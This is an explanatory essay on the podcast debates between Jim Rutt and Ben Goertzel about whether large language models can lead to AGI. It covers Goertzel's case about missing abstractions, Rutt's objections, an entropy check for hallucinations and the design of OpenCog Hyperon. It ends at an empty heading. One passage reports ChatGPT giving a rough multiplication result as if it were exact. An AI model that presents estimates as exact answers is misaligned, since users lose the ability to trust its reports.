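# Jim Rutt and Ben Goertzel on whether large language models can lead to AGI

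## The two speakers, their conversations and the question between them

Ben Goertzel is a mathematician and AI researcher who has spent about three decades trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle tasks well outside what its makers programmed or trained it for, at least as broadly as a person can. Jim Rutt is a former technology executive who hosts a podcast, The Jim Rutt Show, on which Goertzel was a guest eight times between July 2019 and January 2026. In several of those episodes, they discussed whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can lead to AGI. Goertzel argued that LLMs cannot do so alone and should play a supporting role in a system built around something else. Rutt agreed with most of this but disputed some details.

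### The two men

Goertzel holds a doctorate in mathematics from Temple University, and Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over* credits him with helping to popularise the term AGI. Rutt has introduced him as the man who coined it, though in 2023 he added that this was at least according to Wikipedia. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, a 2019 conversation, Goertzel says he introduced the term about fifteen years earlier because he wanted a name to distinguish AI with human breadth from programs good at one thing.

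Goertzel's current project, OpenCog Hyperon, grew out of work he began in the mid-1990s, when he took up the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's idea that a mind is a society of simpler agents. Goertzel put more weight than Minsky did on the behaviour that emerges from the whole network. He founded a company in New York, Webmind, to build such agents and spread them across the internet. It ran out of money when the dotcom boom collapsed in 2001. He then built the Novamente Cognition Engine, and much of its code went into OpenCog, an open-source framework for AGI. His team is now building Hyperon, a ground-up rewrite of OpenCog. Goertzel also leads SingularityNET, a blockchain-based network where anyone can sell AI services.

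When Goertzel says that LLMs are the wrong centre for an AGI, he is also recommending his own product. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 211*, from November 2023, he said his Hyperon team had a couple of dozen people and was fully committed to that one design. If LLMs turned out to be enough, he would have spent much of his career on a slower route to AGI. In 2019 he acknowledged that every AGI project then under way, including his own, might be wrong-headed, and in 2023 he conceded that nobody could confirm or refute his theory until Hyperon ran at a much larger scale. He was also using LLMs himself to translate English into formal logic, and had compared several companies' models at that task.

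Rutt came to the subject from business. Clearer Thinking's *Episode 160* (2023), another podcast on which he was a guest, lists him as a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, and a former chief executive of the domain-name company Network Solutions and chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters. He had followed OpenCog since about 2013, worked with its older version, and argued with its developers that its central store of knowledge, the AtomSpace, needed to run across many machines. He had also started, and by his own account dropped, a side experiment with neural networks full of internal loops, which he meant to train by simulated evolution alone.

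Rutt had a stake in both sides of the debate. In November 2023 he said he still held some AGI tokens, the cryptocurrency of Goertzel's SingularityNET. He was also building Script Helper, an LLM-based tool for screenwriters, and earlier that year he had talked about putting money into open-source language models.

Most of Rutt's objections grew out of his work on Script Helper, an early version of which he demonstrated on Clearer Thinking. The writer types a sentence or two, and the program asks an LLM to expand this into a film synopsis. It then asks the model to turn the synopsis into scenes, each with a title and a short description. The demonstration produced sixteen. Later stages were meant to turn each description into a detailed scene and then into dialogue, and the writer could edit at every step. At the time, Rutt doubted that the prototype would become a product. By November he had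 a small team and was running models from more than one company. He had also found that when a model failed at something, he could often get the same model to repair the failure by having ordinary program code build new prompts from its answers. He calls this skyhooking. His disagreements with Goertzel came from months of trying to get work out of these systems, so they deserve some weight. His agreement deserves slightly less, because he is an old collaborator of Goertzel's and holds tokens.

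### The conversations

The eight appearances are these:

- 15 July 2019. EP3, which The Jim Rutt Show (2019) lists at just under 85 minutes, ranged over AGI, OpenCog, language understanding, robotics and SingularityNET.
- 1 April 2020. The show's *Extra* (2020) dealt with the economy and society after COVID-19 and has no bearing on LLMs.
- 29 January 2021. *Currents 025* (2021) was about decentralising social media, shortly after Facebook had banned Rutt.
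- 18 October 2022. *Currents 072* (2022) took up Goertzel's essay "Three Viable Paths to True AGI", about six weeks before ChatGPT came out.
- 28 November 2023. *EP 211 Ben Goertzel on Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), which they had recorded on 14 November, went through Goertzel's paper on the cognitive strengths and weaknesses of LLMs. It is the main source for the dispute.
- 23 January 2024. *EP 217 Ben Goertzel on a New Framework for AGI* (2024) covered the long paper in which Goertzel and his co-authors set out Hyperon.
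- 1 October 2024. EP 260, with Trent McConaghy as a second guest, was about a merger of cryptocurrency projects in aid of AGI and of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability.
- 22 January 2026. The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 330 Worldviews* was mostly about consciousness, parapsychology and psychedelics, with some discussion of why Goertzel expects superintelligence to be benign.

The last two come from LanguaTalk's *The Jim Rutt Show*, an episode directory that runs from May 2024 to 2 April 2026 and lists no other appearance by Goertzel. Rutt thought the October 2022 appearance was Goertzel's fourth, which matches the list, but in November 2023 he thought he was closing the sixth, while the list gives five. No missing episode has turned up, and Rutt hedged the number, so a miscount is the most likely explanation.

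The conversations were interviews rather than debates. Rutt invited Goertzel, a friend, to explain a recent essay or paper, asked him to start with the main thesis, and interrupted when something did not match his own experience. In October 2022 he hardly disagreed. He had been playing with GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, and he too felt that such systems lacked a level that human thinking has. A year later he pushed back more often, for instance on whether an LLM could write a decent letter. Neither Rutt nor anyone else in the conversations defended the view that LLMs would become AGI. Someone who holds that view would have pressed Goertzel harder and on different points.

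Each transcript opens with a notice that neither the show nor Goertzel has revised the text, and the show asks readers to check with it before quoting. The transcripts contain obvious errors, such as "Adam's space" for AtomSpace and "Dalai" for DALL-E. A paraphrase can still be accurate despite such errors, but a word-for-word quotation may attribute to either man something he never said.

### What the terms mean

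Goertzel usually explained AGI by contrast with narrow AI, which does particular tasks well but can't transfer that skill to different ones. His example in 2019 was a chess program that plays at grandmaster level but can't play checkers until someone reprograms it. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072* he used AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts how proteins fold. He said it did poorly on "floppy" proteins, which settle into different shapes depending on the chemicals around them, and that it would improve only if someone gave it new data or changed the algorithm, not by thinking for longer. A human expert, he said, would at least try to work out an unfamiliar kind of molecule, even one from another planet.

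The definition doesn't say how general a system must be. Goertzel credits a mathematical answer to Marcus Hutter and to Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who once worked for Goertzel. They score an agent by its average success over every task that a computer could specify, giving simpler tasks more weight. The score is the sum over all tasks μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ), where V(μ) is the agent's expected reward on task μ and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so a task whose shortest description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

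Goertzel pointed out two difficulties with using this as a measure. First, the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so choosing a different language changes the weights and can change the ranking. Second, people do badly on it, because we evolved for life on the surface of one planet and are hopeless at tasks such as finding our way through an eight-dimensional maze. For practical purposes, he therefore used humans as the standard. He said on Digital Disruption that an AGI can generalise beyond its teaching and programming roughly as well as people can.

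That definition does not include a test. Rutt liked the one that Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed, in which a robot has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. In the same 2022 conversation, Goertzel replied that it was conceivable, though he did not say he believed it, that no common human task requires general intelligence. With enough data and computing time, engineers could train a narrow system for any one of them. He argued that the concept of general intelligence would still make sense, since it concerns what a system does when nobody has done the task a million times before. This position is reasonable, but it means that no list of tasks an AI has mastered can settle whether it is an AGI, so two people can look at the same impressive system and still disagree.

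An LLM is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units with adjustable connections. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then tune it for particular uses. Nearly all current LLMs use the transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. Goertzel's thesis in 2023 was about systems of this kind, not neural networks in general, and he could imagine other neural designs that would reach AGI.

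A cognitive architecture, such as OpenCog, is a design for a whole mind, including its kinds of memory, learning and reasoning and how they work together. Many cognitive architectures store knowledge as explicit symbols and apply logical rules to them, which makes them good at exact inference but poor at handling raw images or ordinary speech. Neural networks have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, and a neural-symbolic system combines the two approaches. In 2019, Goertzel described how this might work in OpenCog. A neural network might recognise what is in a video and pass the results to a reasoning engine, which could in turn help when the network got stuck. He expected such hybrids to become very important within three or four years, as progress with neural networks alone slowed.

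### Which part should be the hub

Three or four years later, LLM progress had plainly not stalled, and the question had changed. According to Goertzel, the AGI field had split into people who thought LLMs were the way to reach AGI and people who thought they were the wrong approach. He considered himself a moderate, between the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had likened neural networks to enormous lookup tables, and researchers who thought LLMs needed only a few more tweaks to get there.

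In EP 211 Goertzel argued that this dispute was partly unnecessary, because hardly any serious design consists of an LLM alone. He described OpenAI's approach, partly by guesswork because the company had not published the details, as a group of LLMs that call on other programs when needed, such as DALL-E for pictures and Wolfram Alpha for mathematics. Hyperon also has many components, which can include LLMs. The two designs differ in their hub, the component that holds the central representation and calls on the others. OpenAI uses LLMs as the hub, while Hyperon uses the AtomSpace, a network of explicit knowledge and programs, with any LLM at the edge feeding into it. Goertzel also thought Google DeepMind might train several kinds of neural network together, with the LLM as only one of them. He thought none of these approaches was stupid, but he claimed that a system with LLMs at its centre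 would not reach human level however many tools its builders attached, while a system with something else at its centre might get there faster with an LLM's help than without it.

Rutt had already arrived at half of this on his own. Five months earlier, on Clearer Thinking, he compared the LLM to Broca's area, the region of the brain that produces speech, and predicted that the next big step would be to surround it with symbolic and evolutionary AI. He expected the combination to be spectacular even if LLMs never improved on GPT-4. He left open which part would control the system.

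Whether the LLM is the hub of a system depends on the test used, as Rutt's own software shows. In Script Helper, ordinary code determines each step and the LLM runs only when called, so by the test of control the LLM is not the hub. But the code contains no knowledge of films. Everything in the script that depends on knowing how people talk or how a love affair might end comes from the LLM or the writer. Goertzel asked which form of representation and learning has the more central role. His wording favours a test based on the source of this knowledge, and by that test the LLM is the hub.

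The refinement makes Goertzel's position more plausible and harder to refute. Few builders of LLM systems need to contest the blunt claim that a bare LLM will never be an AGI, because they are adding memory, search and other tools anyway. The claim about hubs does contradict what the largest companies were doing in 2023. But if one of their systems reached AGI after years of such additions, a defender of Goertzel could reply that the additions had become the real hub. To rule out that reply, Goertzel has to name something that an LLM lacks and that no addition can supply.

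## What language models lack: Goertzel's argument and Rutt's objections

According to Goertzel, LLMs lack a good stock of concise abstractions, which are short general descriptions that still apply to cases nobody has met before. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) described an LLM's knowledge as a huge collection of special cases, with weights that pick out the ones relevant to the situation at hand. He argued that attaching other programs would not change this. His claim was about realistic amounts of computing power, not mathematical impossibility, and he cited a result by Schuurmans that an existing language model with an external memory can in principle carry out any computation.

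### From surface patterns to missing abstractions

On The Jim Rutt Show in October 2022, Goertzel said that "deep" networks mostly learn shallow patterns, because they work with sequences of words and don't build a model of the situation the words describe. His example, which he thought came from Gary Marcus, was a puzzle about getting a large table through a small door. The network's answer was to use a table saw, which is a bench with a blade sticking up through it, not a saw for cutting tables in half. Goertzel pointed out that the network had been trained on carpentry manuals that explain this, so it already had the information it needed.

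He then appealed to learning theory, in which finding a concise abstraction of experience is roughly equivalent to being able to generalise beyond it. For example, a list of a million worked multiplications helps with similar problems, while the method children learn at school fits on a page and works for numbers of any length. In one of the paper's examples, from mid-2023, ChatGPT multiplied 598,384,893,993 by 9,499,944 and got only the first three digits right. Goertzel took this for a fair estimate that the system had presented as exact, but it was about a thousand times too small.

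On The Jim Rutt Show in November 2023, Goertzel said that people form abstractions because they had to act in a world. Early humans who could guess how an animal might attack next survived more often than those who could handle only the attacks they had already seen, and the same went for finding food or a mate. This is a plausible account of how people came to abstract, but it doesn't show that acting in a world is the only way to learn to do it. Goertzel himself had said a year earlier that he would be happy for an AGI to get there by a different route.

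Goertzel thought that LLMs do abstract, but not well enough, and he didn't think they would become good enough. He accepted that OthelloGPT, a small transformer, had learned a real abstraction. Researchers had trained it only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, then found a representation of the board in its internal states, although nobody had described the board to it. But an Othello board is tiny and the training games covered it thoroughly, whereas text covers the real world only in part. He therefore expected an LLM's picture of the world to be a patchwork of fragments that don't quite fit together.

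He drew two predictions from this. The first was that LLMs would fail at long chains of original reasoning, because errors compound. If each step in an argument has an independent 99% chance of being sound, a 100-step argument has about a 37% chance of being sound, and a 1,000-step argument about 0.004%. Goertzel thought the error rate per step in 2023 was much higher than 1%. He wrote that it felt intuitively clear to him that no variation on transformers would reach the human level at this kind of reasoning, by which he meant the level of PhD research.

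Some of Goertzel's examples were already becoming outdated when he published them. In June 2023 the logician Selmer Bringsjord illustrated GPT-4's weakness with its answer to this problem: find an integer n such that, if n is prime, every positive integer is prime. Any non-prime integer works, because in logic a false statement implies every statement. By September, GPT-4 with a code-running plugin got it right.

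The second prediction was that LLMs would lack deep creativity. Goertzel asked GPT-4 for a poem about the beauty of failure in the style of the Beat poets, and it wrote tidy rhymed stanzas. It wrote stanzas again when he asked for none, and asking for fewer clichés made no difference. He blamed the training objective, since the most probable continuation of a text is seldom the most interesting.

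Another of Goertzel's experiments makes me-too blandness seem less inevitable. He had used transformers trained on the novelist Philip K. Dick's writing and on his own to produce lyrics for his rock band, and the results were much stranger. If the same kind of network can produce both bland and strange writing, some of the blandness must come from the choice of training text and the later tuning. Goertzel regarded the strange lyrics as imitation too, and thought that current transformers could not give a work the overall coherence of an Allen Ginsberg poem.

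Goertzel combined the two predictions in a thought experiment about a world whose whole population was eight billion LLMs that could graduate from MIT and the Berklee College of Music. He thought that such a world would keep recycling what it had and never produce an Einstein or a Thelonious Monk. He admitted that he might seem to be defining AGI as whatever LLMs couldn't do yet, and said this was a temptation to watch out for. But he argued that the way the systems work explains these particular failures.

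### Skyhooking and the hallucination check

Skyhooking, Rutt's trick of prompting a model to fix its own failures, suggested that some limits were easier to get around than Goertzel implied. Goertzel found this interesting but repeated that an LLM with additions would not reach human level.

The paper contains a better reply, based on an attempt by Goertzel's team to use LLMs as a search engine for music. A request for romantic instrumental pop with no vocals returned Ed Sheeran and Coldplay, and a request for something halfway between the country singer Garth Brooks and the composer Arnold Schoenberg returned invented songs, including "The Twelve-Tone Two-Step". The team got useful results once it had the LLM translate each request into a list of tags for mood, movement and voice, which an ordinary music search engine could use. Goertzel argued that most of the general intelligence in this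 arrangement belonged to the person who had worked out how to divide the job. The same applies to skyhooking, at least as Rutt practised it, because Rutt decided what to ask next. But Goertzel accepted that an LLM that designed such an application by itself would be a step towards AGI, and that upgrades to existing systems might achieve this.

The two men had independently devised the same skyhook for hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to make things up. Rutt tested models by asking for the ten most famous guests on his podcast. On Clearer Thinking he reported that GPT-3.5 invented about half the names, while GPT-4 got nine or ten right. Google's Bard, he told Goertzel later, got none. He had also noticed that true answers tend to stay the same when you repeat a question, while invented ones vary. So he asked a question 50 times and measured the entropy of the answers, a number that is low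 when they agree and high when they scatter:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of replies that give answer i. If 48 of 50 replies name one city and two name another, the shares are 0.96 and 0.04, and the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If the replies are spread evenly over ten cities, each share is 0.1 and the entropy is about 3.3 bits. A program can accept the most common answer in the first case and flag the answer in the second as a likely invention. Goertzel's version had the LLM rephrase the question each time, which also shows whether the answer depends on the wording. Neither man published the method, and someone else wrote it up first.

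The check measures whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are true. A model that misunderstood table saws in the same way every time would score zero bits and pass. A question with many correct answers, such as a request for any prime number, could score high even if every answer were correct.

Goertzel thought that such tricks, or probes that read a network's internal activity, could remove most hallucinations without a big change in design. Two months earlier he had written that a thorough solution seemed to need a fundamentally different approach. The two statements are compatible if filtering out false answers is different from understanding why they are false. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that people make up strange things all the time but can usually tell them apart from reality, and that a filter added to an LLM would not give it that ability.

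Rutt told Goertzel to talk to a judge or a prosecutor, saying that honest witnesses confabulate at a huge rate. Goertzel guessed that a brain scan could distinguish a real memory from a constructed one even when the witness couldn't. I find this reply weak even if his guess is right, because it puts the witness in the same position as an LLM, unable to detect an invention that an outsider with a probe could. It leaves Goertzel with the more modest claim that people check themselves against reality more often and more reliably than LLMs do.

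### Ordinary scientists and journeyman screenwriters

Rutt also questioned Goertzel's standard. He said most working scientists don't make surprising leaps either; they work on ideas that are probably right, because that is how they get funding. Goertzel agreed, but replied that an LLM couldn't yet do science as well as a master's student. Rutt accepted that, as he had already concluded that the models he had tried couldn't write scientific papers.

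Goertzel had tested GPT-4's limits with a way to take the directional derivative of a data structure, an obscure piece of mathematics that he and his colleague Greg Meredith had invented and believed to be new. He gave GPT-4 the definition and asked whether the usual rules of calculus held, and it worked through them competently. It then defined the second derivative in a way that he thought any mathematician would find unpromising, and corrected this only after he explained the problem. He concluded that GPT-4 could carry out routine mathematical work but not choose which direction to take, and said it wouldn't surprise him if GPT-6 could write an average master's thesis.

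Rutt's point somewhat weakens the thought experiment. A world of only average scientists might not produce an Einstein either. Human science advances partly because people differ and a few are very unusual, so Goertzel needs to show that none of his eight billion LLMs would be unusual in the same way, but he only assumed it.

Rutt and Goertzel disagreed less about creativity. Rutt's team had independently settled on the word "banality" for what LLMs produce by default, though Rutt had found that clever prompting could move them well away from it. People in the film industry had told him that Script Helper's screenplays were about as good as a professional journeyman's first draft. Goertzel readily believed this. He said his own team's models could play a decent twelve-bar blues solo but weren't Jimi Hendrix, and Rutt agreed that his program wasn't James Cameron. Rutt's evidence was informal,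 and a person supplied the original idea and chose among the results at several stages. But the evidence shows that a system can be bland by default and still do paid work at an ordinary professional standard.

They disagreed more sharply about letters. Goertzel said that LLMs couldn't write a good letter, only a form letter. Rutt answered that he had first used GPT-3.5 to write a letter resigning from a board of advisers, and that after about two prompts the letter was better than he would have written himself.

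Rutt's strongest objection took up only a minute. He had come to think that human intelligence consists largely of heuristics (rules of thumb), and that these are not quite the same as abstractions. Goertzel said they were two aspects of the same thing, because a heuristic must summarise the many cases it works in, and an abstraction is useful only if it generates heuristics. Rutt disagreed, saying the abstraction need not be visible because it can be contained in the heuristic. Goertzel began to explain the mathematics of the duality, but Rutt changed the subject.

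Rutt should have pressed this objection further. If abstractions can be hidden inside working habits, then seeing only a vast library of patterns in an LLM's design doesn't show that the abstractions are missing. OthelloGPT's representation of the board was hidden this way until researchers looked for it. Goertzel would then have to rely on what LLMs fail to do, and that evidence changes with every new model.

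### How each man's view moved

Goertzel continued to see neural networks as useful components of a larger system, but he raised his estimate of how much they could do. In 2019, he expected progress with neural networks alone to stall, but he was already connecting them to OpenCog. In 2022, before ChatGPT, he called them a potentially significant component of an AGI, and in 2023 he described LLMs as valuable components. He had written in 2015 that nobody had achieved complex language processing with a purely neural or similar approach, and in 2023 he quoted that passage and said part of it was no longer true.

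Rutt's position moved further. In 2022 he used computer wargames to explain why he felt such systems were missing a level. He estimated he had played between 2,500 and 5,000 sessions across perhaps 200 or 300 titles, and he could pick up an unfamiliar game quickly because he had learned general patterns. Game-playing AIs, by contrast, needed hundreds of millions of games. By November 2023 he was telling people to let the LLM solve its own problems first.

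Yet Rutt still denied that LLMs had any deep judgement, because he considered them feed-forward networks, in which signals pass from input to output without looping back. Goertzel corrected him slightly, saying they are mostly feed-forward. Rutt's reason also fits badly with his own practice of skyhooking, which sends the model's output back to it as new input, so the whole system has a loop even if the network doesn't. He may have been right that the models he was using lacked deep judgement, but a feed-forward design doesn't prove it.

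### The predictions against the results of 2026

Goertzel's prediction about research-level reasoning has failed in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's LLM, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

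A defender of Goertzel could say that Alpöge guided the approach, much as Goertzel had guided GPT-4. That defence doesn't work for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations in October 2026, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. Goertzel had said that a method that cleverly recombines what a field knows would struggle to surprise the field's experts, but this result overturned an assumption on which many researchers had built their own results.

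Goertzel would find it difficult to reply that these systems are no longer LLMs in his sense. In his paper, he explicitly counted hybrids with outside tools as LLM systems, so long as the LLM coordinates the tools and deals with the user. He also knew that developers were already using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to tune LLMs. He excluded only radically new designs, such as a transformer trained jointly with a large knowledge graph, or one that replaces the standard learning algorithm. An LLM with reinforcement learning and a proof checker therefore falls inside his definition, and the results count against him unless the internal models contain something radically new.

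The proof checker helps explain where Goertzel's reasoning went wrong. His worry about compounding errors assumes that a bad step stays in the argument. If a checker rejects each bad step and the model tries again, then 1,000 steps at 99% reliability take about 1,010 attempts, and the finished chain is sound. But a checker can't determine which of many valid steps is worth taking. Goertzel had cited research showing that LLMs were bad at this kind of planning, and they have since improved at it.

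His picture of a patchwork has held up better. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every close variant of a question. A system that firmly understands a problem should still solve it when the wording changes slightly. But the test gives Goertzel only limited support, because the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong, and 73% of the errors came from visual perception. The results are therefore better evidence of poor visual perception than of poor reasoning.

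In a more recent debate, published by the podcaster Liron Shapira as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel said that nobody had foreseen the pattern in which AI was reaching human or superhuman abilities. His description is fair, since AI systems can overturn a central assumption of computer science and still get easy questions about pictures wrong.

Goertzel's remaining case is narrower than the one he made in 2023. Both mathematical results answered questions people had already posed, so he could still argue that LLMs won't found a new science or a new style of music. The theorems are also weak evidence about art. No program can reliably reject a dull poem the way Lean rejects a false step in a proof, so human readers still have to do it, as the screenwriters did for Script Helper.

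## Goertzel's alternative: how OpenCog Hyperon is meant to work

If LLMs lack a good stock of concise abstractions, one remedy is to build a system that stores abstractions explicitly and reasons about them. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system at length. Hyperon is a software framework on which people could build many kinds of AI. Goertzel hopes to use it to implement CogPrime, a theory of the mind that dates from 2012. Hyperon could work well as software even if CogPrime turned out to be a poor theory.

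Hyperon's basic arrangement goes back to Goertzel's earlier systems. Webmind, his system of the 1990s, spread knowledge and activity over many agents. Its successor, Novamente, instead had one central store of knowledge and a set of processes that took turns working on it. OpenCog inherited that layout in 2008. Two developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, later connected OpenCog to a neural network library and found it far slower than the networks. OpenCog was also hard to use, and by about 2020 several developers wanted to start again.

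### A store of knowledge that holds its own programs

Hyperon's central store, the AtomSpace, is a metagraph. In an ordinary graph, each link joins two nodes, as in "Alice knows Bob". A link in a metagraph can join any number of items, and it can point to another link or to a whole sub-network. A metagraph can therefore represent "Carol doubts that Alice knows Bob" directly, as a link from Carol to the link between Alice and Bob. Nodes and links are both called Atoms, and each can carry numbers, such as how probable a statement is. Potapov explains that an ordinary graph database could encode all this only with dummy nodes, which its search methods aren't built to handle.

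Programs for the AtomSpace are written in MeTTa, a language the team invented. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2022, Goertzel called it probably the most abstract programming language ever created and said he hoped some university would teach it to first-year students to get rid of 99% of them. He had long thought that AGI researchers should avoid inventing languages, because so many had found after 30 years that they had spent their careers on programming languages. He went ahead because his team had already built several prototypes and knew what it needed.

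MeTTa's basic operation is matching patterns that contain blanks. Suppose the AtomSpace holds the rule `(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))`, where `$x` can stand for anything. To find out what follows from Socrates being human, a program searches for `(Implies (Human Socrates) $y)`. The interpreter looks for values of `$x` and `$y` that make the rule and the query identical. Setting `$x` to Socrates makes the `Human` parts match, so `$y` must be `(Mortal Socrates)`.

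The same operation can run from conclusions back to facts. In another of Potapov's examples, the store contains the facts that Fritz croaks and eats flies, and the rules that anything that does both is a frog and that frogs are green. If a program queries the store for something green, the interpreter works back through the rules and returns Fritz.

These rules are ordinary AtomSpace entries, which a MeTTa program can search for, add and remove. A program can therefore rewrite its own rules while it runs. The drawback is that very little in the language is fixed. Adam Vandervorst, another developer, took a simple rule for adding one to a number and renamed its parts until it read like a rule about making money. He also describes a change to the meaning of the comma that broke a colleague's code.

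### Drawing conclusions and choosing premises

Hyperon's main reasoning method is Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which works with uncertain statements. The following example is an illustration and doesn't come from the show. Imagine a collection of animals in which half are frogs and 60% eat flies. Among the frogs, 90% eat flies, and 80% of the green animals are frogs. What share of the green animals eat flies? If A stands for green, B for frog and C for fly-eating, PLN's deduction rule gives:

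P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) + (1 − P(B|A)) × (P(C) − P(B) × P(C|B)) / (1 − P(B))

The first part covers the green frogs and comes to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second covers the green animals that aren't frogs. Fly-eating frogs make up 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the whole collection, which leaves 0.15 for other animals that eat flies. Since animals other than frogs make up half the collection, 0.15 / 0.5 = 30% of them eat flies. Animals other than frogs make up 20% of the green animals, so they add 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the answer is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78.

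The rule assumes that once you know whether an animal is a frog, knowing its colour doesn't help you predict its diet. That can easily be wrong. If the other green animals are all caterpillars, the true figure is 0.72, and if they are all fly-eating lizards, it is 0.92. With an explicit calculation, you can at least see where the assumption came in.

Deciding which statements to combine is harder for a reasoning system than the arithmetic. Goertzel and colleagues call this decision the biggest challenge for PLN and for every other logical reasoner. An AtomSpace with 300 million Atoms contains about 45 quadrillion pairs, and nearly all of them are useless.

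Hyperon's first solution is Economic Attention Networks (ECAN), which treats importance as a currency. Each Atom has separate balances of short-term and long-term importance, and Atoms pass importance along their links according to how much they help with the system's current goals. Atoms whose short-term balance exceeds a threshold form the "attentional focus", roughly the system's working memory. In the frog example, a question about what green animals eat would raise the balances of the two statements about frogs, while a statement about where frogs lay their eggs would stay below the threshold.

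Goertzel told Rutt in 2022 that this amounts to evolution even though it contains no genetic algorithm. Importance serves as fitness. The system picks two important statements as parents, and inference crosses them to produce a third, with uncertainty serving as mutation. The new statement then competes for importance. The comparison is helpful, but fitness here means usefulness to the current goals, not truth. A false statement that kept seeming relevant would have many descendants, and only accurate probabilities would keep them in check.

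Hyperon's design also includes evolutionary algorithms. MOSES, an older OpenCog component, keeps a population of small programs, scores them, and builds new candidates from what the better ones have in common. Goertzel's team has used evolutionary methods to learn procedures and to invent new logical concepts, which the system can then test by inference.

In the longer run, the team wants Hyperon to learn from experience which inferences to make. It would solve simple problems, generalise from the sequences of steps that worked, and apply what it learned to slightly harder problems. This was still a plan in October 2023. Nil Geisweiller, PLN's lead developer, had written a brute-force reasoner in a few lines of MeTTa that could work forwards from premises or backwards from conclusions, and it did things the old OpenCog never could. But he was still waiting for a version of MeTTa that would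 let a program prune the search.

### Cognitive synergy and the neural networks at the edge

Goertzel doesn't expect any one of these methods to be enough. His term "cognitive synergy" means that when one method gets stuck, another can use its partial results to help. For example, if a chain of inference stalls, a program learner can search the data for new patterns about the concepts in that chain. Importance values can reduce the number of inferences to try, and inference can help identify which programs are worth evolving.

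This is why the methods share one store. In a conventional modular system, each part hides its workings and passes on only finished results. Goertzel said on The Jim Rutt Show in 2019 that OpenCog had no such clean boundaries, and that its algorithms worked on the same graph at the same time, mostly exchanging probabilities. Rutt extended the idea to perception, pointing out that in people and animals, an understanding of the whole scene seems to flow back and help identify the objects in it. Goertzel agreed, and guessed that neural networks for vision captured roughly the first half-second of what the brain does, before slower thinking joins in.

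Neural networks, including LLMs, can connect to Hyperon through an interface that makes them look like part of the AtomSpace. A MeTTa program could then query an LLM much as it would search the graph. Hyperon could also learn links between an Atom, such as the one for "cat", and the pattern of activity that pictures of cats produce in a vision network.

One of the exercises in the 2023 paper shows what each part might do. The task is to find how many ferrets will be on an island in 2000 if a hundred arrive at the start of 1990, with unlimited food and a growth rate of 1.3 per year. An LLM would supply common sense and help translate the English into logic. PLN would infer that the population grows exponentially for ten years, and an algebra program would calculate 100 × e^13, or about 44 million ferrets.

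The plan is sensible, but the exercise doesn't show that it needs an AtomSpace. Minerva, a Google language model tuned for such work, had reportedly solved about 30% of a set of similar problems. Goertzel and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 was already quite good at them by September 2023.

### Why Goertzel prefers this hub

Potapov uses a chess example to argue for a shared representation. An LLM asked to play can call a chess program such as DeepMind's MuZero. But suppose the user wants checkmate with a rook, or wants the system to play on two boards and move the same type of piece on both each turn. Potapov argues that the LLM couldn't pass such a request on, because it has no information about the position and MuZero has none about the request. This is a good objection to the thin connections of 2023, but it is less persuasive against LLM hubs in general, because a builder could have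 the chess program return the position and its best few moves as text, and the LLM could choose among them.

On The Jim Rutt Show in 2023, Goertzel gave three reasons of his own, the first of which was reflection. An LLM specialises in finding patterns in sequences, but it is a program, not a sequence, so it is poorly suited to studying itself. Hyperon looks for patterns in a metagraph, and is itself a metagraph that includes the record of what it has done.

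That removes an obstacle to self-understanding, but Goertzel and colleagues say the learning and reasoning algorithms still have to be smart enough to make sense of what they find. The plan to attach neural networks would also limit self-understanding, because the more reasoning Hyperon delegates to LLMs, the less of its own reasoning it can inspect. Hyperon wraps outside code, including whole networks, in what it calls a grounded Atom, and MeTTa can't query the definition inside one as it can an ordinary rule.

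He also thought the design suited science, which depends on logical reasoning and exact descriptions of repeatable procedures. One of his co-authors, Zarathustra Goertzel, proposed taking informal proof sketches, which LLMs show promise at writing, and translating them into formal logic so that automated provers could work on them. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 confirm that combining LLMs with formal logic is useful, but they came from LLMs working with a proof checker, without anything like an AtomSpace at the centre.

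Goertzel relied on evolution to make Hyperon creative. He said that crossover, which combines parts of two parents, works better on MeTTa programs than on neural networks. A likely reason is that a branch of one program often still works inside another, while the effect of a connection in a neural network depends on the rest of that network. Evolution still requires a way to score candidates, and a song is as hard to score automatically in Hyperon as it is with an LLM.

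### Rutt's challenges

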